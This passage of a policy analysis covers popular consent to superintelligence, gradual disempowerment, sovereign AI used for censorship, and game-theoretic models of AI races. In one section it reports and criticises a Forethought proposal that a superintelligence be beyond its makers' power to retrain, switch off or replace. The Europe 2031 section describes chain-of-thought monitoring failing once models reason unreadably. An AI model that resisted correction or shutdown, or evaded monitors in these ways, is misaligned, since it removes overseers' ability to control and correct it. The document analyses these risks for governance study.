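A milder version of the argument holds that the public should write the rules AI systems follow, and leaves aside whether companies should build the systems. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, criticises Anthropic for writing its models' principles itself. He argues that publishing them makes the company transparent but doesn't give it democratic authorisation. He notes that Anthropic had already tested a constitution drafted with public input, which put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility than the company's own. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) sets more precise conditions than "buy-in" for this "public authorship": credible representation, open records, and a duty on the adopting body to accept proposals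 or explain why it departs from them. But helping to write a model's principles does not amount to agreeing that a company may build a more dangerous model, and a model may not follow its principles.

### How a state could gain sovereignty as its people lose it

The second premise could hold even without a sudden takeover by machines, because people could lose the power to decide while elections and parliaments continue. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states serve their citizens both because citizens can vote or protest and because states need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This need may matter more than votes and protests, and it is easy to overlook because every state so far has had it. AI could weaken it in three ways.

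The first is through taxes. Most governments depend on taxing workers' income, which gives them a reason to educate workers and listen to them. If AI systems produced most of the output, revenue would come mainly from AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income from oil or similar sources and need less from their citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, and it obscures the more relevant case, in which a state keeps its citizens comfortable but gives them little say. Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, suggests that strong institutions can survive such income.

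The second is through the security forces. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and a government that harms the population they come from risks a coup or a mutiny. Automated surveillance and autonomous weapons would leave fewer people able to refuse. They might also let a government predict and stop protests before they put pressure on it.

The third is through law and administration. Officials and judges apply rules with some discretion, and citizens can question them. If AI systems drafted the laws, advised the ministers and decided the cases, few people could follow the process without help from another AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe countries "where nominally humans hold sovereignty and even vote for their preferences", while the important decisions are disconnected from citizens and even from politicians.

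States automate these functions because rivals do, because it is cheaper, and because software doesn't take bribes or build a following of its own. Kulveit and colleagues do not discuss sovereign AI programmes, but their argument implies that a state that ran its tax base, police and administration on domestic AI would depend less on its own people as well as on foreign suppliers. The state would be more sovereign in the sense that ministries usually intend, while its people would be less sovereign. Its rulers might keep firm control over the systems for a time, but later they too might be unable to manage without them, which would be a passive loss of control.

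The obvious remedies can make the problem worse. *Token Taxes* proposes that governments legislate to tax AI use while they still have a reason to care about citizens. Kulveit and colleagues also list taxes on AI revenue as a possible measure, but they warn that a state which distributes AI wealth gains leverage over everyone who receives it. They add that a country which limits AI alone may fall behind countries that don't, so such limits are stopgaps unless states coordinate. Supporters of popular sovereignty therefore have a practical reason to favour a safety coalition over a race, since a people can keep its influence at home more easily if its government isn't competing with governments that no longer rely on their own people.

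In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the feedback loops in this picture only ever make matters worse and that society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that in practice people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and may do so before a technology has arrived. The petitions and bills of 2025 and 2026 fit his account well. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they argue that economic, cultural and political pressures reinforce each other and that AI-assisted policing could weaken protest. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing, since mobilisation has the best chance while governments still need the people who mobilise. Neither side has measurements, though Kulveit and colleagues suggest some, such as the complexity of legislation and the share of corporate decisions that AI systems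 make.

### Sovereign AI as an instrument of repression

A state can use AI against its people's authority without superintelligence. *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, a Just Security article by people who co-wrote Freedom House's annual report on internet freedom, argues that sovereign AI may serve censorship and surveillance, above all in authoritarian countries. Thailand heavily censors criticism of the monarchy, and its science agency has released Pathumma, a language model trained to understand Thai culture. The article predicts that such models will absorb those restrictions, which is reasonable, but it does not report a test of Pathumma.

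They have firmer evidence from China, where the rules require chatbots to follow the Communist Party line on sensitive topics. In November 2025 the research lab Gazzetta found that a chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek contained more information about Chinese labour organising than ChatGPT or Google's Gemini did, and suppressed it more aggressively. A model with extensive local knowledge, which many sovereign AI programmes promise, can still withhold it from local people. But China and Vietnam apply their rules to foreign chatbots as well as domestic ones, so the censorship depends on jurisdiction and does not require a state-owned model.

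Domestic ownership also makes it easier for a government to cut its people off from the global internet. A senior scientist on Iran's national AI platform, which was announced in March 2025, said it would work even if the country were completely disconnected from the global internet. That might protect Iranians from sanctions, but it would also let the government keep its own services running during a shutdown like the one it imposed in response to the protests of January 2026.

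Democracies have a weaker form of the problem. New America's *Re-Coding Agency* (2025) asks "sovereignty for whom?" and suggests that many national projects move public money to technology elites while exposing citizens to surveillance. It praises India's public digital infrastructure as an alternative model but warns that the infrastructure may strengthen state surveillance. Officials can still direct these systems, so this is not loss of control in the safety researchers' sense. But it does suggest that a government's promise to keep AI under sovereign control is a poor indicator of whether its people will have any control over it.

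### Popular and Indigenous digital sovereignty

Some movements claim digital sovereignty for people directly. In Brazil, the technology wing of the Homeless Workers' Movement speaks of "popular digital sovereignty" and builds its own tools, including a messaging service that lets customers hire workers from the movement without a commercial platform. The movement's aims are largely economic: who owns the software, who profits from it, and whether workers can run it themselves. The Brazilian government uses "sovereignty" in a more conventional sense. Its July 2024 plan put $4 billion into AI, including about $1 billion for state-owned technology firms. Just Security reports that civil society organisations pressed for safeguards for fundamental rights.

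Indigenous data sovereignty has more developed rules. First Nations in Canada adopted principles of ownership, control, access and possession in the late 1990s, and an international alliance published principles in 2019 that include collective benefit and authority to control. The Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media built its own Māori speech recognition and licenses its data on terms meant to keep the benefits with the community. These movements insist that a community can refuse the use of its data or attach conditions to it.

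Indigenous claims to data sovereignty mostly do not address loss of control. A community that withholds its recordings can keep a company from profiting from them, but it can't stop a system that the company trains on other data. Removing one community's contribution from a finished model is also difficult. Even so, the experience of Indigenous peoples is useful for the consent argument. The 2007 United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples uses the standard of free, prior and informed consent, given through a people's own institutions. This is much closer to a usable procedure than "buy-in" is, although governments and companies have often treated it as a mere duty to consult. Kulveit and colleagues also see a warning in the history of Indigenous cultures in North America, which they cite as an example of how a people's art and connections can flourish while its influence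 stays small. They think humanity as a whole might end up in a similar position.

### Objections

Popular consent might favour a race, since voters who fear China more than they fear superintelligence could tell their government to build it first. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing "We should arm democracies with AI", and an electorate might agree with him. Amodei has since called for slowing the pace, according to Miotti, and recent American polls favour prohibition, but opinion can change after an attack or a rival's breakthrough. Locke and Rousseau offer a partial answer, which is that a majority may not vote away its successors' right to vote. But a majority that believed its laboratories could keep control of superintelligence would not think it was doing so. The statement's scientific condition is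 therefore essential, because it alone in the text would restrain a public eager to race.

Defenders of the companies could say that people already consent by using chatbots in enormous numbers. Locke thought merely travelling on a country's roads was tacit consent to its government. David Hume replied that this was like saying a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule because he doesn't jump into the sea. Hume's reply is stronger in the case of AI, since people who have never used a chatbot would bear the risk too.

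The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence* raises a free-market objection. It would leave most questions to families, churches and businesses so that different people can reach different answers, but it accepts that public policy must settle questions that allow only one answer for everyone. Whether to build superintelligence seems to be such a question, because nobody could opt out of the result.

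Foreigners pose a harder problem for the argument. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (2026) urges American voters to take "the reins of power" from AI companies, comparing them to the passengers who voted before attacking the hijackers of their plane on 11 September 2001. But most of the people at risk are not American and have no vote. *The Perpetual Technological Cage*, a forum post on the statement, objects that all of humanity would share the risks while the benefits went to the United States, China or both. A column in South Africa's Daily Maverick raises the idea of a referendum, since a company can now influence people on every continent.

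If the all-affected principle is right, a national electorate can refuse an AI project on its own territory, because refusing may deprive foreigners of some benefits but exposes them to no new danger. It can't accept the danger for them, so American voters could stop an American project but couldn't authorize one alone. This supports a coalition, but it also puts popular sovereignty in conflict with national sovereignty, because the US government would treat a Nigerian say over an American laboratory as interference. Another difficulty is that China has no competitive elections, so its government's agreement would be weak evidence of what its people want.

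Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* suggests that technology could help, because it is already possible to ask hundreds of millions of people the same question in the same week. It also claims that giving more people a say would address both the danger of AI escaping human control and the danger of governments losing their sovereignty. This again conflates the two dangers, since a worldwide vote might make a decision legitimate without making the resulting system any easier to switch off.

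Some critics doubt that there is anything to consent to. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that the people predicting superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it, and that their forecasts are politics in disguise. If superintelligence is a fantasy, the second premise fails. But Hinton, Bengio and Russell also take the prospect seriously, and they are not building it to sell. The companies' power is worrying even if the forecasts are wrong. Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, doubts the same corporate stories but still describes AI development as a way for corporations to make themselves the centre of social authority.

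The last objection is that consent to a poorly understood risk may be empty. A patient who agrees to an operation expects the surgeon to know roughly how often it kills people. No one can give a comparable figure for superintelligence, and experts disagree about whether the danger exists at all. The statement addresses this by requiring scientific consensus as well as public agreement, which is sensible but gives scientists much of the decision. The public never gets to choose if scientists never agree, and if they agree on something false, the public consents on that basis and cannot withdraw its consent once the system no longer obeys.

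Smaller decisions would help with both problems. Public bodies could authorise one step in capability at a time, based on published test results, and only while people could still shut the system down. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends a similar approach for the rules that govern models, which the public would adopt openly and then renew or amend. Applying this approach to training would require an authority that could refuse the next step, and few countries have jurisdiction over a frontier developer.

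## Models of how states choose between racing and restraint

A public that could refuse the next step in AI might still accept it if it expected another country to take it first. Researchers use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when a state does better by holding back. Most of their models have two players, in effect the United States and China. Newer work considers middle powers, states that have substantial economic or diplomatic influence but cannot match those two in frontier AI.

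### The first race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That team succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

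Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e. The same cut adds a risk of ε in the one case out of n in which the team would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is

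$$1 - \frac{\mu}{en}$$

when μ is less than en, and zero otherwise. Put μ at 1, so that talent can matter as much as dropping every precaution. With full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. With half the enmity, it falls to zero for two teams and 60 per cent for five.

Knowing more about rivals increases the risk of disaster, because a leader who sees another team close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. If two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent.

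A politician who describes any foreign lead in AI as subjection raises e, the enmity between teams, and a government that starts its own frontier project raises n, the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging projects, which lowers n. The effect of n is easy to exaggerate, though, because every team in the model has the same prospects, while most national projects are far from the frontier. The model also cannot represent a government that hates its rival but would still rather lose to it than lose control of AI, because the two outcomes have the same value at full enmity.

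### The trust dilemma

In November 2024 an advisory commission to the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the two assumptions behind a race to build superintelligence: the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, and states understand this and put their survival first. They argue that these assumptions make the race extremely dangerous.

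A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack the leader's data centres before the project was finished. Secrecy would not help much, because a rival would either steal the research and keep pace or have more reason to attack. Racing also makes loss of control worse and more likely. A system that could defeat any army would threaten its makers if it escaped. Rivals would have time to copy or sabotage the work unless the system improved very fast, and that speed would leave little time to develop methods of control. Even a controlled system would give the few people running it the means to overthrow the democratic government that the race was meant to defend.

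For these reasons Katzke and Futerman see a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, rather than the usual prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Neither state gains by switching alone, whether both are holding back or both are racing.

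With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will. Katzke and Futerman say their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint. But the chance would then have to be much higher, for example one in two if mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10.

They also describe a case in which a state would race. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it abstains, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. A government that considers domination as bad as extinction will build it. Inspections that cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 per cent would reverse the choice. So would a mild enough view of domination, since a government that thought it half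 as bad as extinction would already be close to indifferent. Sovereignty language could matter a good deal here, because it often presents the loss of national independence as the death of the nation.

### When a moratorium pays

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, remove the limit on how bad a disaster can be. Each of two states either races or pauses. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A disaster costs both states C, whoever causes it, and C can be greater than 1. A state that pauses has a safety level s of 1, and one that races has 0.85, which means a 15 per cent chance of disaster if it wins. For state i facing state j, the expected payoff is

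$$EU_i = P(i\text{ wins})\,[s_i-(1-s_i)C] + P(i\text{ loses})\,[s_j(1-W)-(1-s_j)C].$$

The chance of winning depends on the gap in capability, on who is racing, and on σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Let r be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If the rival pauses, a state does better by pausing too when

$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-\exp(-B)\right)r - 1, \qquad B = \frac{1-s}{\sigma}.$$

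If the rival races, a state does better by pausing alone only when

$$C \ge \frac{sW}{1-s}\left(\exp(B)-1\right)r - 1.$$

For two evenly matched states (r = 0.5), the formulas give these values of C:

| Assumptions | Each state will pause if the other does | Each state will pause even if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | from 1.6 | from 8.9 |
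| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | from 0.8 | from 2.2 |
| Smaller prize, little uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | from 0.8 | from 5.9 |

Below the first threshold both states race, and above the second both pause. Between them the states face a trust dilemma. Unequal states can also end up in what Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, where the leader pauses because its lead lets it be careful, and the laggard races because it sees no other chance to win. With the assumptions in the first row and a lead of 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that a state gains by racing, this happens when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

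A C of 1.6 means that losing control is 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Anyone who expects extinction would set C far higher, so the model seems to imply that worried governments should already be willing to pause together. This result depends heavily on the 15 per cent risk of disaster, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers but which a government can doubt. If racing gave the same speed but a government put the risk at 1 per cent, the first threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 38. Persuading governments that loss of control would be terrible is therefore not enough if they think it very unlikely.

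Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, and cite petitions, polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. This is the weakest part of the paper, since Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and a summit declaration requires little of its signatories. Two of the paper's seven authors also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the prohibition that the model supports. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the model has only two players and a single move. They expect more players to make a stable pause harder to achieve, which matters if sovereignty policies produce more frontier developers.

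### The Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* is the bleakest of the models for middle powers. It has no equations, and almost everything in it follows from the assumption that once AI systems do most AI research, the best AI also improves fastest. The leader's advantage can then only grow until it has a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. In its scenarios, the superpowers race with heavy state support, and the race ends with one state dominating the rest, with humans losing control and going extinct or permanently losing their power, or with a laggard starting a war because it can see it is losing.

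Middle powers have little chance in such a race and cannot stop it alone. They can ally with a superpower and hope that it wins and then respects their sovereignty, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". For this to work, the superpower must build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a major war. Even then, the middle power would have no recourse if the superpower decided to take its territory or overrule its laws.

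Alignment with a superpower can look much better than this. According to Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, the United Arab Emirates gave up on full technological independence in exchange for access to advanced American models and investment in data centres, and became "a valued partner, not a vassal state". But the Emirates bargained with capital and energy that American companies need now, and a state with superintelligence might not need them. Although the Emirates' success is good evidence about alignment today, it is therefore poor evidence about the end of the race.

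If AI progress levels off before AI can automate research, the compounding advantage disappears, and so does most of the case against having a patron. The paper describes this future as harder to predict. It still forecasts that middle powers will lose diplomatic influence if superpower companies automate much of their economies, and it presents democracies as especially vulnerable to mass manipulation by AI.

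### An agreement among middle powers

The same researchers have designed an international agreement through which middle powers could try to prevent superintelligence without waiting for the superpowers. It would take effect once its members represented at least 20 per cent of world GDP and 20 per cent of world population. They chose these thresholds so that the coalition could put real pressure on the superpowers without needing one of them as a founding member.

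Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. They would also agree in advance which kinds of AI research were too dangerous and what penalty each breach would bring, escalating from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and complete economic isolation. Members would impose the penalties together so that no single member faced all the retaliation. In extreme cases they would treat dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. Few middle powers could strike an American or Chinese data centre and expect to survive the response, so members would probably have to rely mainly on the economic measures.

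The population threshold requires a different coalition from the usual one. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia have more than a quarter of world GDP but less than a tenth of the world's people. To meet the threshold, they would need India, or a group of countries as populous as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil combined. An agreement that addressed only European fears of superintelligence would probably not take effect, because governments in those countries often care more about dependence on foreign technology.

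The agreement is meant to work alongside rules for checking compliance, such as those in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, less than the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Inspectors would monitor any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead the coalition, and think an American pause without China would gain only about six months. They admit that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

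MIRI argues that a coalition can succeed without the countries that refuse to join if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. A coalition of middle powers would control only part of this. The Netherlands has the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and South Korea makes much of the memory, so members could slow the supply of new chips. However, they could not control the chips already installed in American and Chinese data centres.

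The most serious objection is that members might defect. The United States could deal with each one separately, offering one data centres and guaranteed access to models, or threatening another with tariffs or the end of intelligence cooperation. One defender of the plan suggests that heavy penalties for leaving might help, but he also thinks the coalition needs leaders who are convinced of the danger. A government that joined mainly to reduce its dependence on American technology could reasonably leave if Washington offered it a better deal, while one that believed superintelligence might kill everyone, or permanently end its country's independence, would be harder to persuade.

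A government could also turn away from the coalition without a bribe, out of concern for its sovereignty. The agreement would limit members' freedom to do AI research and might oblige them to join a confrontation. A government worried mainly about its independence might prefer to spend the money on its own weapons, including nuclear ones.

### Access, leverage or a model of their own

Other advisers tell middle powers to make the most of their dependence. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* warns against assuming that AI will always be easy to buy, but also against concluding that every country must build its own.

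Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects American companies to build superintelligence and imagines the United States producing 99 per cent of world GDP. Because Washington needs allies to beat China, Forethought advises middle powers to host data centres, adopt American AI widely and buy shares in the companies, in return for guaranteed access. If Washington refuses, they should be ready to turn to China and sell it chips and chipmaking equipment. Later, they could demand kill switches that would let them destroy the machines in American data centres if the United States withdrew access.

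If all that failed, Forethought suggests, middle powers should demand that superintelligence itself refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. For this to bind the United States, Americans would have to be unable to retrain, switch off or replace the system. Forethought concedes that this involves "an insane degree of irrevocable hand-off to AI". The arrangement would protect national sovereignty by deliberately giving up human control. Corrigibility would threaten the allies, since the people correcting the system would be American.

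Leicht (2026) estimates in *The Moonshot* that building a frontier model together would cost middle powers roughly $500 billion over four years. About $275–300 billion would go on 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the data centres to house them. Another $80 billion would buy off political opposition, for instance through electricity subsidies and payments to the regions that host data centres, and $65 billion would pay staff, many of them recruited from American labs. Most of the rest would go on buying existing AI companies and renting computers until the new ones were ready. These items add up to about $500 billion, and none of them is for safety research.

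Chip counts indicate the difficulty. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) put the United States at the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips in October 2025, China at 231,000, and the other G7 countries together at 79,000. Leicht's project would need nearly forty times as many chips as those G7 countries had, without adjusting for the faster speed of Blackwell chips. Brookings' *Middle Power AI Agency* accordingly argues that scattered national projects costing a few billion dollars each are unlikely to change the balance.

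Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely members, and that Britain, Japan and South Korea would probably prefer their own arrangements with Washington. To stop the United States from blocking chip sales, the coalition would threaten to withhold lithography machines and materials that American chipmakers need. He also argues that a cheaper project that stayed a few months behind the frontier would not be worth having as a guarantee of sovereignty. If Washington cut off access to the best models, second-best ones would not help much, and if it did not, buying American models would be cheaper. But he doubts treasuries would ever approve the money and concludes that "none of this will happen".

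*The Future's Not Set*, a reply by the blogger guywj, proposes a coalition that would first use its members' strong positions in the supply chain to bargain for access, and would build a model only if that failed. He admits that the Dutch monopoly on lithography machines has so far brought the Netherlands more American pressure than influence, because Washington can retaliate over security, finance and trade, but he thinks that pooling several such positions might work better. He adds that the United States could pick off the allies one by one under either plan, so it makes sense to test cheaply whether they will stay together. The same test would be useful for the agreement to prevent superintelligence, which would put its members under at least as much pressure.

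### A worked example

The probabilities in this example are invented and are only for comparing the strategies. A middle power wants to come out of the AI race self-governing and safe. If it relies on a patron, it succeeds only if there is no major war (0.9), no loss of control (0.8), and the patron respects its independence afterwards (0.7). Multiplying these gives a 0.50 chance of success.

If a state builds its own model, it has a 10 per cent chance of reaching the frontier, after which it doesn't need anyone's goodwill. If it fails, it depends on its patron again. Its project also adds a competitor to the race, which reduces the chance of avoiding loss of control from 80 to 70 per cent.

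A coalition to prevent superintelligence is worth 0.95 if it holds together and the superpowers stop. If it falls apart, the probability that the offended patron respects the country's independence drops from 0.7 to 0.5.

| Strategy | Calculation | Result | Result without loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on a patron | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Build its own model | 0.9 × 0.7 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7) | 0.46 | 0.66 |
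| Join a coalition that fails | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Join a coalition that binds | assumed | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If A is the best alternative and F the value of a failed coalition, joining is the best choice when the coalition's chance of binding exceeds

$$q^* = \frac{A-F}{0.95-F}.$$

With loss of control included, the coalition needs a chance of about 24 per cent. A government that sees AI only as a matter of dependence in effect sets the loss-of-control factor to 1, as in the last column. Building its own model then becomes the best alternative, and the coalition needs a chance of about 41 per cent. That government would therefore be more inclined to build and more reluctant to join, even with the same allies.

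Part of this reversal comes from the assumption that a failed project leaves the country no worse off than before, which ignores the $500 billion and any American retaliation. Under that assumption, and without loss of control, building beats relying on a patron even with a 1 per cent chance of success. If a failed project offended the patron as much as a failed coalition does, building would be worth 0.50 instead of 0.66. Relying on the patron would again be the best alternative, and the coalition's threshold would be 36 per cent.

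The first result is also fragile, because it assumes that the new project makes loss of control more likely even if it never gets near the frontier. If only a successful project raised that risk, building would be worth 0.52, slightly more than relying on the patron, with loss of control included. Those who argue against national models on safety grounds therefore need to show that unsuccessful projects also do harm, for example by provoking others to hurry or by releasing weights that anyone can misuse.

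The chance that the patron respects its client matters more. If it were 0.9 instead of 0.7, relying on the patron would be worth 0.65 and the coalition would need a 49 per cent chance of binding. The threshold also depends on how much the coalition can achieve. If the superpowers only slowed down, and a coalition that held together were worth 0.7 instead of 0.95, the threshold would be 42 per cent even with loss of control included.

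Retaliation against a failed coalition also has a large effect. If the patron did not retaliate, failure would leave the country where it started, at 0.50, and joining would be worthwhile at any odds. If retaliation lowered the chance of the patron respecting the country's independence to 0.3, the coalition would need a 39 per cent chance of binding for joining to be worthwhile. A superpower can therefore discourage governments from joining just by convincing them that it would punish them if the coalition failed.

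## What European policy texts say is being lost

A government's willingness to race depends partly on whether it fears only dependence or also loss of control over AI, so it matters which of these European officials and their advisers write about. This section compares five recent texts by who they describe as losing control, to whom, and what remedy the writers want.

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, wrote two of these texts. *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) presented a package of proposals on chips, cloud computing and AI on 3 June, and *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 7 July. *Europe 2031* (2026), published on 11 June, is a scenario in which Daan Juijn and six co-authors, mostly researchers and think-tank staff, imagine AI making Europe powerless within five years. Independent experts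 wrote *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), which they finished in September. The oldest text, *White flag festival* (2025), is a scenario about a dependent Netherlands by Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations.

| Text | Who loses control? | To whom? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, sovereignty package | The EU's industry, public bodies and citizens | A few non-EU suppliers, and governments that can exploit dependence on them | European technology from chips to software, more suppliers, trusted partners |
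| European Commission, cybersecurity plan | European authorities and operators of critical infrastructure | Foreign companies and governments that decide who may use the best models; attackers equipped with AI | European testing of models before release, agreed criteria for access, a plan for withdrawn access |
| Europe 2031 | Europe, above all its governments | Washington, Beijing and a few people in Silicon Valley | Data centres, a coalition of middle powers, labour reform, robotics, a positive vision of AI |
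| *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* | Europe and its citizens | Foreign suppliers of frontier AI; shocks that AI makes possible | Guaranteed access, economic strength, safety |
| Clingendael | Dutch citizens and their democracy | Foreign systems and the interests behind them; automation itself | Only implied: regulatory oversight and domestic debate |

Some entries in the table are judgement calls, especially in the last two rows, but the loser is always European and the winner is nearly always foreign. Only Clingendael plainly describes people giving way to machines.

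### What the Commission means by control

The Commission defines technological sovereignty as Europe's ability to develop, control and scale the technologies, services and data that its economy, security and society depend on, while reducing dependencies and resisting foreign interference. The threat in this definition comes from abroad. The EU relies on outside suppliers for more than 80 per cent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. European companies' share of the European cloud market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022, and three American companies hold over 70 per cent.

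The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort cloud services into four levels of sovereignty. The criteria cover control over the service and its software supply chain, the location of infrastructure and staff, the handling of data that AI models process in use, and cybersecurity. They do not cover whether anyone could correct the models that a cloud runs. That omission is reasonable in a law about clouds, but an official who heard that a service had the highest level could easily assume that the rating covered this too.

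The Commission promises that its planned AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres, will ensure "autonomous control over core physical and digital infrastructure". Here "autonomous" means free from foreign interference, but a safety researcher might take it to mean that machines run the infrastructure by themselves.

Human oversight appears in the package in a list of EU values that also includes transparency, equality and accessibility. The Commission regards these values as already embedded in EU legislation, which is partly true of human control. The code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act names loss of control among the risks that signatories must assess. The EU may therefore have addressed sovereignty and loss of control in different laws, which is reasonable as long as the laws don't undercut each other.

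The Commission's goals of reducing dependence and limiting dangerous AI capabilities might conflict over open source. In June it promoted open-source software as a way to reduce dependence and make code easier to inspect. In July it warned that open-source AI models were catching up with the best closed ones and would put dangerous hacking abilities within reach of criminals. The conflict is narrow because most open-source software has nothing to do with frontier AI, but it concerns some of the models that matter most for safety.

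The two worries meet again when some companies give only chosen customers early access to models with strong hacking abilities. The Commission concedes that safety may justify this, but objects that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine who gets the models. A European power company may have to wait while attackers improve their own tools, so a safeguard against misuse becomes a sovereignty problem for those it excludes.

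In response, the Commission plans a European blueprint by the end of 2026, with criteria for deciding which organisations should have access and what security they need. The blueprint, which would not bind the companies, should also cover what the EU does if a company or a foreign government withdraws access, as the US government did with Anthropic's models in June.

The cybersecurity plan is mainly concerned with attackers who use AI, but its proposal for a European testing capacity in 2027 could also strengthen human control. Most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. The test results would help the Commission's AI Office enforce the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to request access to a model, require measures to reduce risk, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its global turnover. It can also ask a company to withdraw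 a model from the European market. Withdrawal would stop Europeans from buying a dangerous model, but the company could still run it outside the EU, for example in California.

### Why Europe 2031 sets loss of control aside

Juijn and colleagues tell their story through Caroline Dubois, a fictional Commission official, and Christian Vogt, a German founder in Silicon Valley. In 2027 criminals use a powerful open model for a wave of ransomware attacks, and the organisations that had switched early to weaker European AI suffer most. The wave eases only when the United States and China ban open frontier models, a safety measure that also makes Europe more dependent on closed American models.

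In one scenario, Washington rations AI by country in 2029, and most of Europe ends up in the second tier. By 2031 the United States is trying to seize ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced chips. Europe can become an American protectorate, turn to China or decline alone. People still control AI at this point, but only a handful of them, in San Francisco, Washington and Beijing.

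Human control does weaken in the 2028 part of the scenario, when AI stops reasoning in language that humans can read. Many current models write out intermediate steps before answering, and testers check those steps for signs of deception or bad plans. This monitoring fails if the steps become unreadable. In the scenario, the new models break the tools that regulators relied on, and the EU's AI Office, already in proceedings against two American developers, has no capacity to respond. The summary then moves on to American pressure over ASML's exports.

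In Europe 2031's *About* (2026), Juijn and colleagues acknowledge that some of the subjects they touch on only briefly are "arguably more pressing" than sovereignty, and add, "This was deliberate." They say there is a serious chance that advanced AI goes badly wrong, through misuse, extreme concentration of power or a failure to align AI with human values, and that the worst cases could include "human extinction or its permanent disempowerment". One of them, Philip Fox, co-wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Somebody who had read only the story might wrongly conclude that its writers didn't care about losing control of AI, which is a good reason not to infer what people believe from what a policy text leaves out.

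Their reason is that Europe "must preserve its agency and leverage if it is to do anything at all", including reducing the risks of AI. They also expect a stronger Europe to be a more responsible counterweight to the major powers, citing Europe's record on fundamental rights and its code of practice for AI models.

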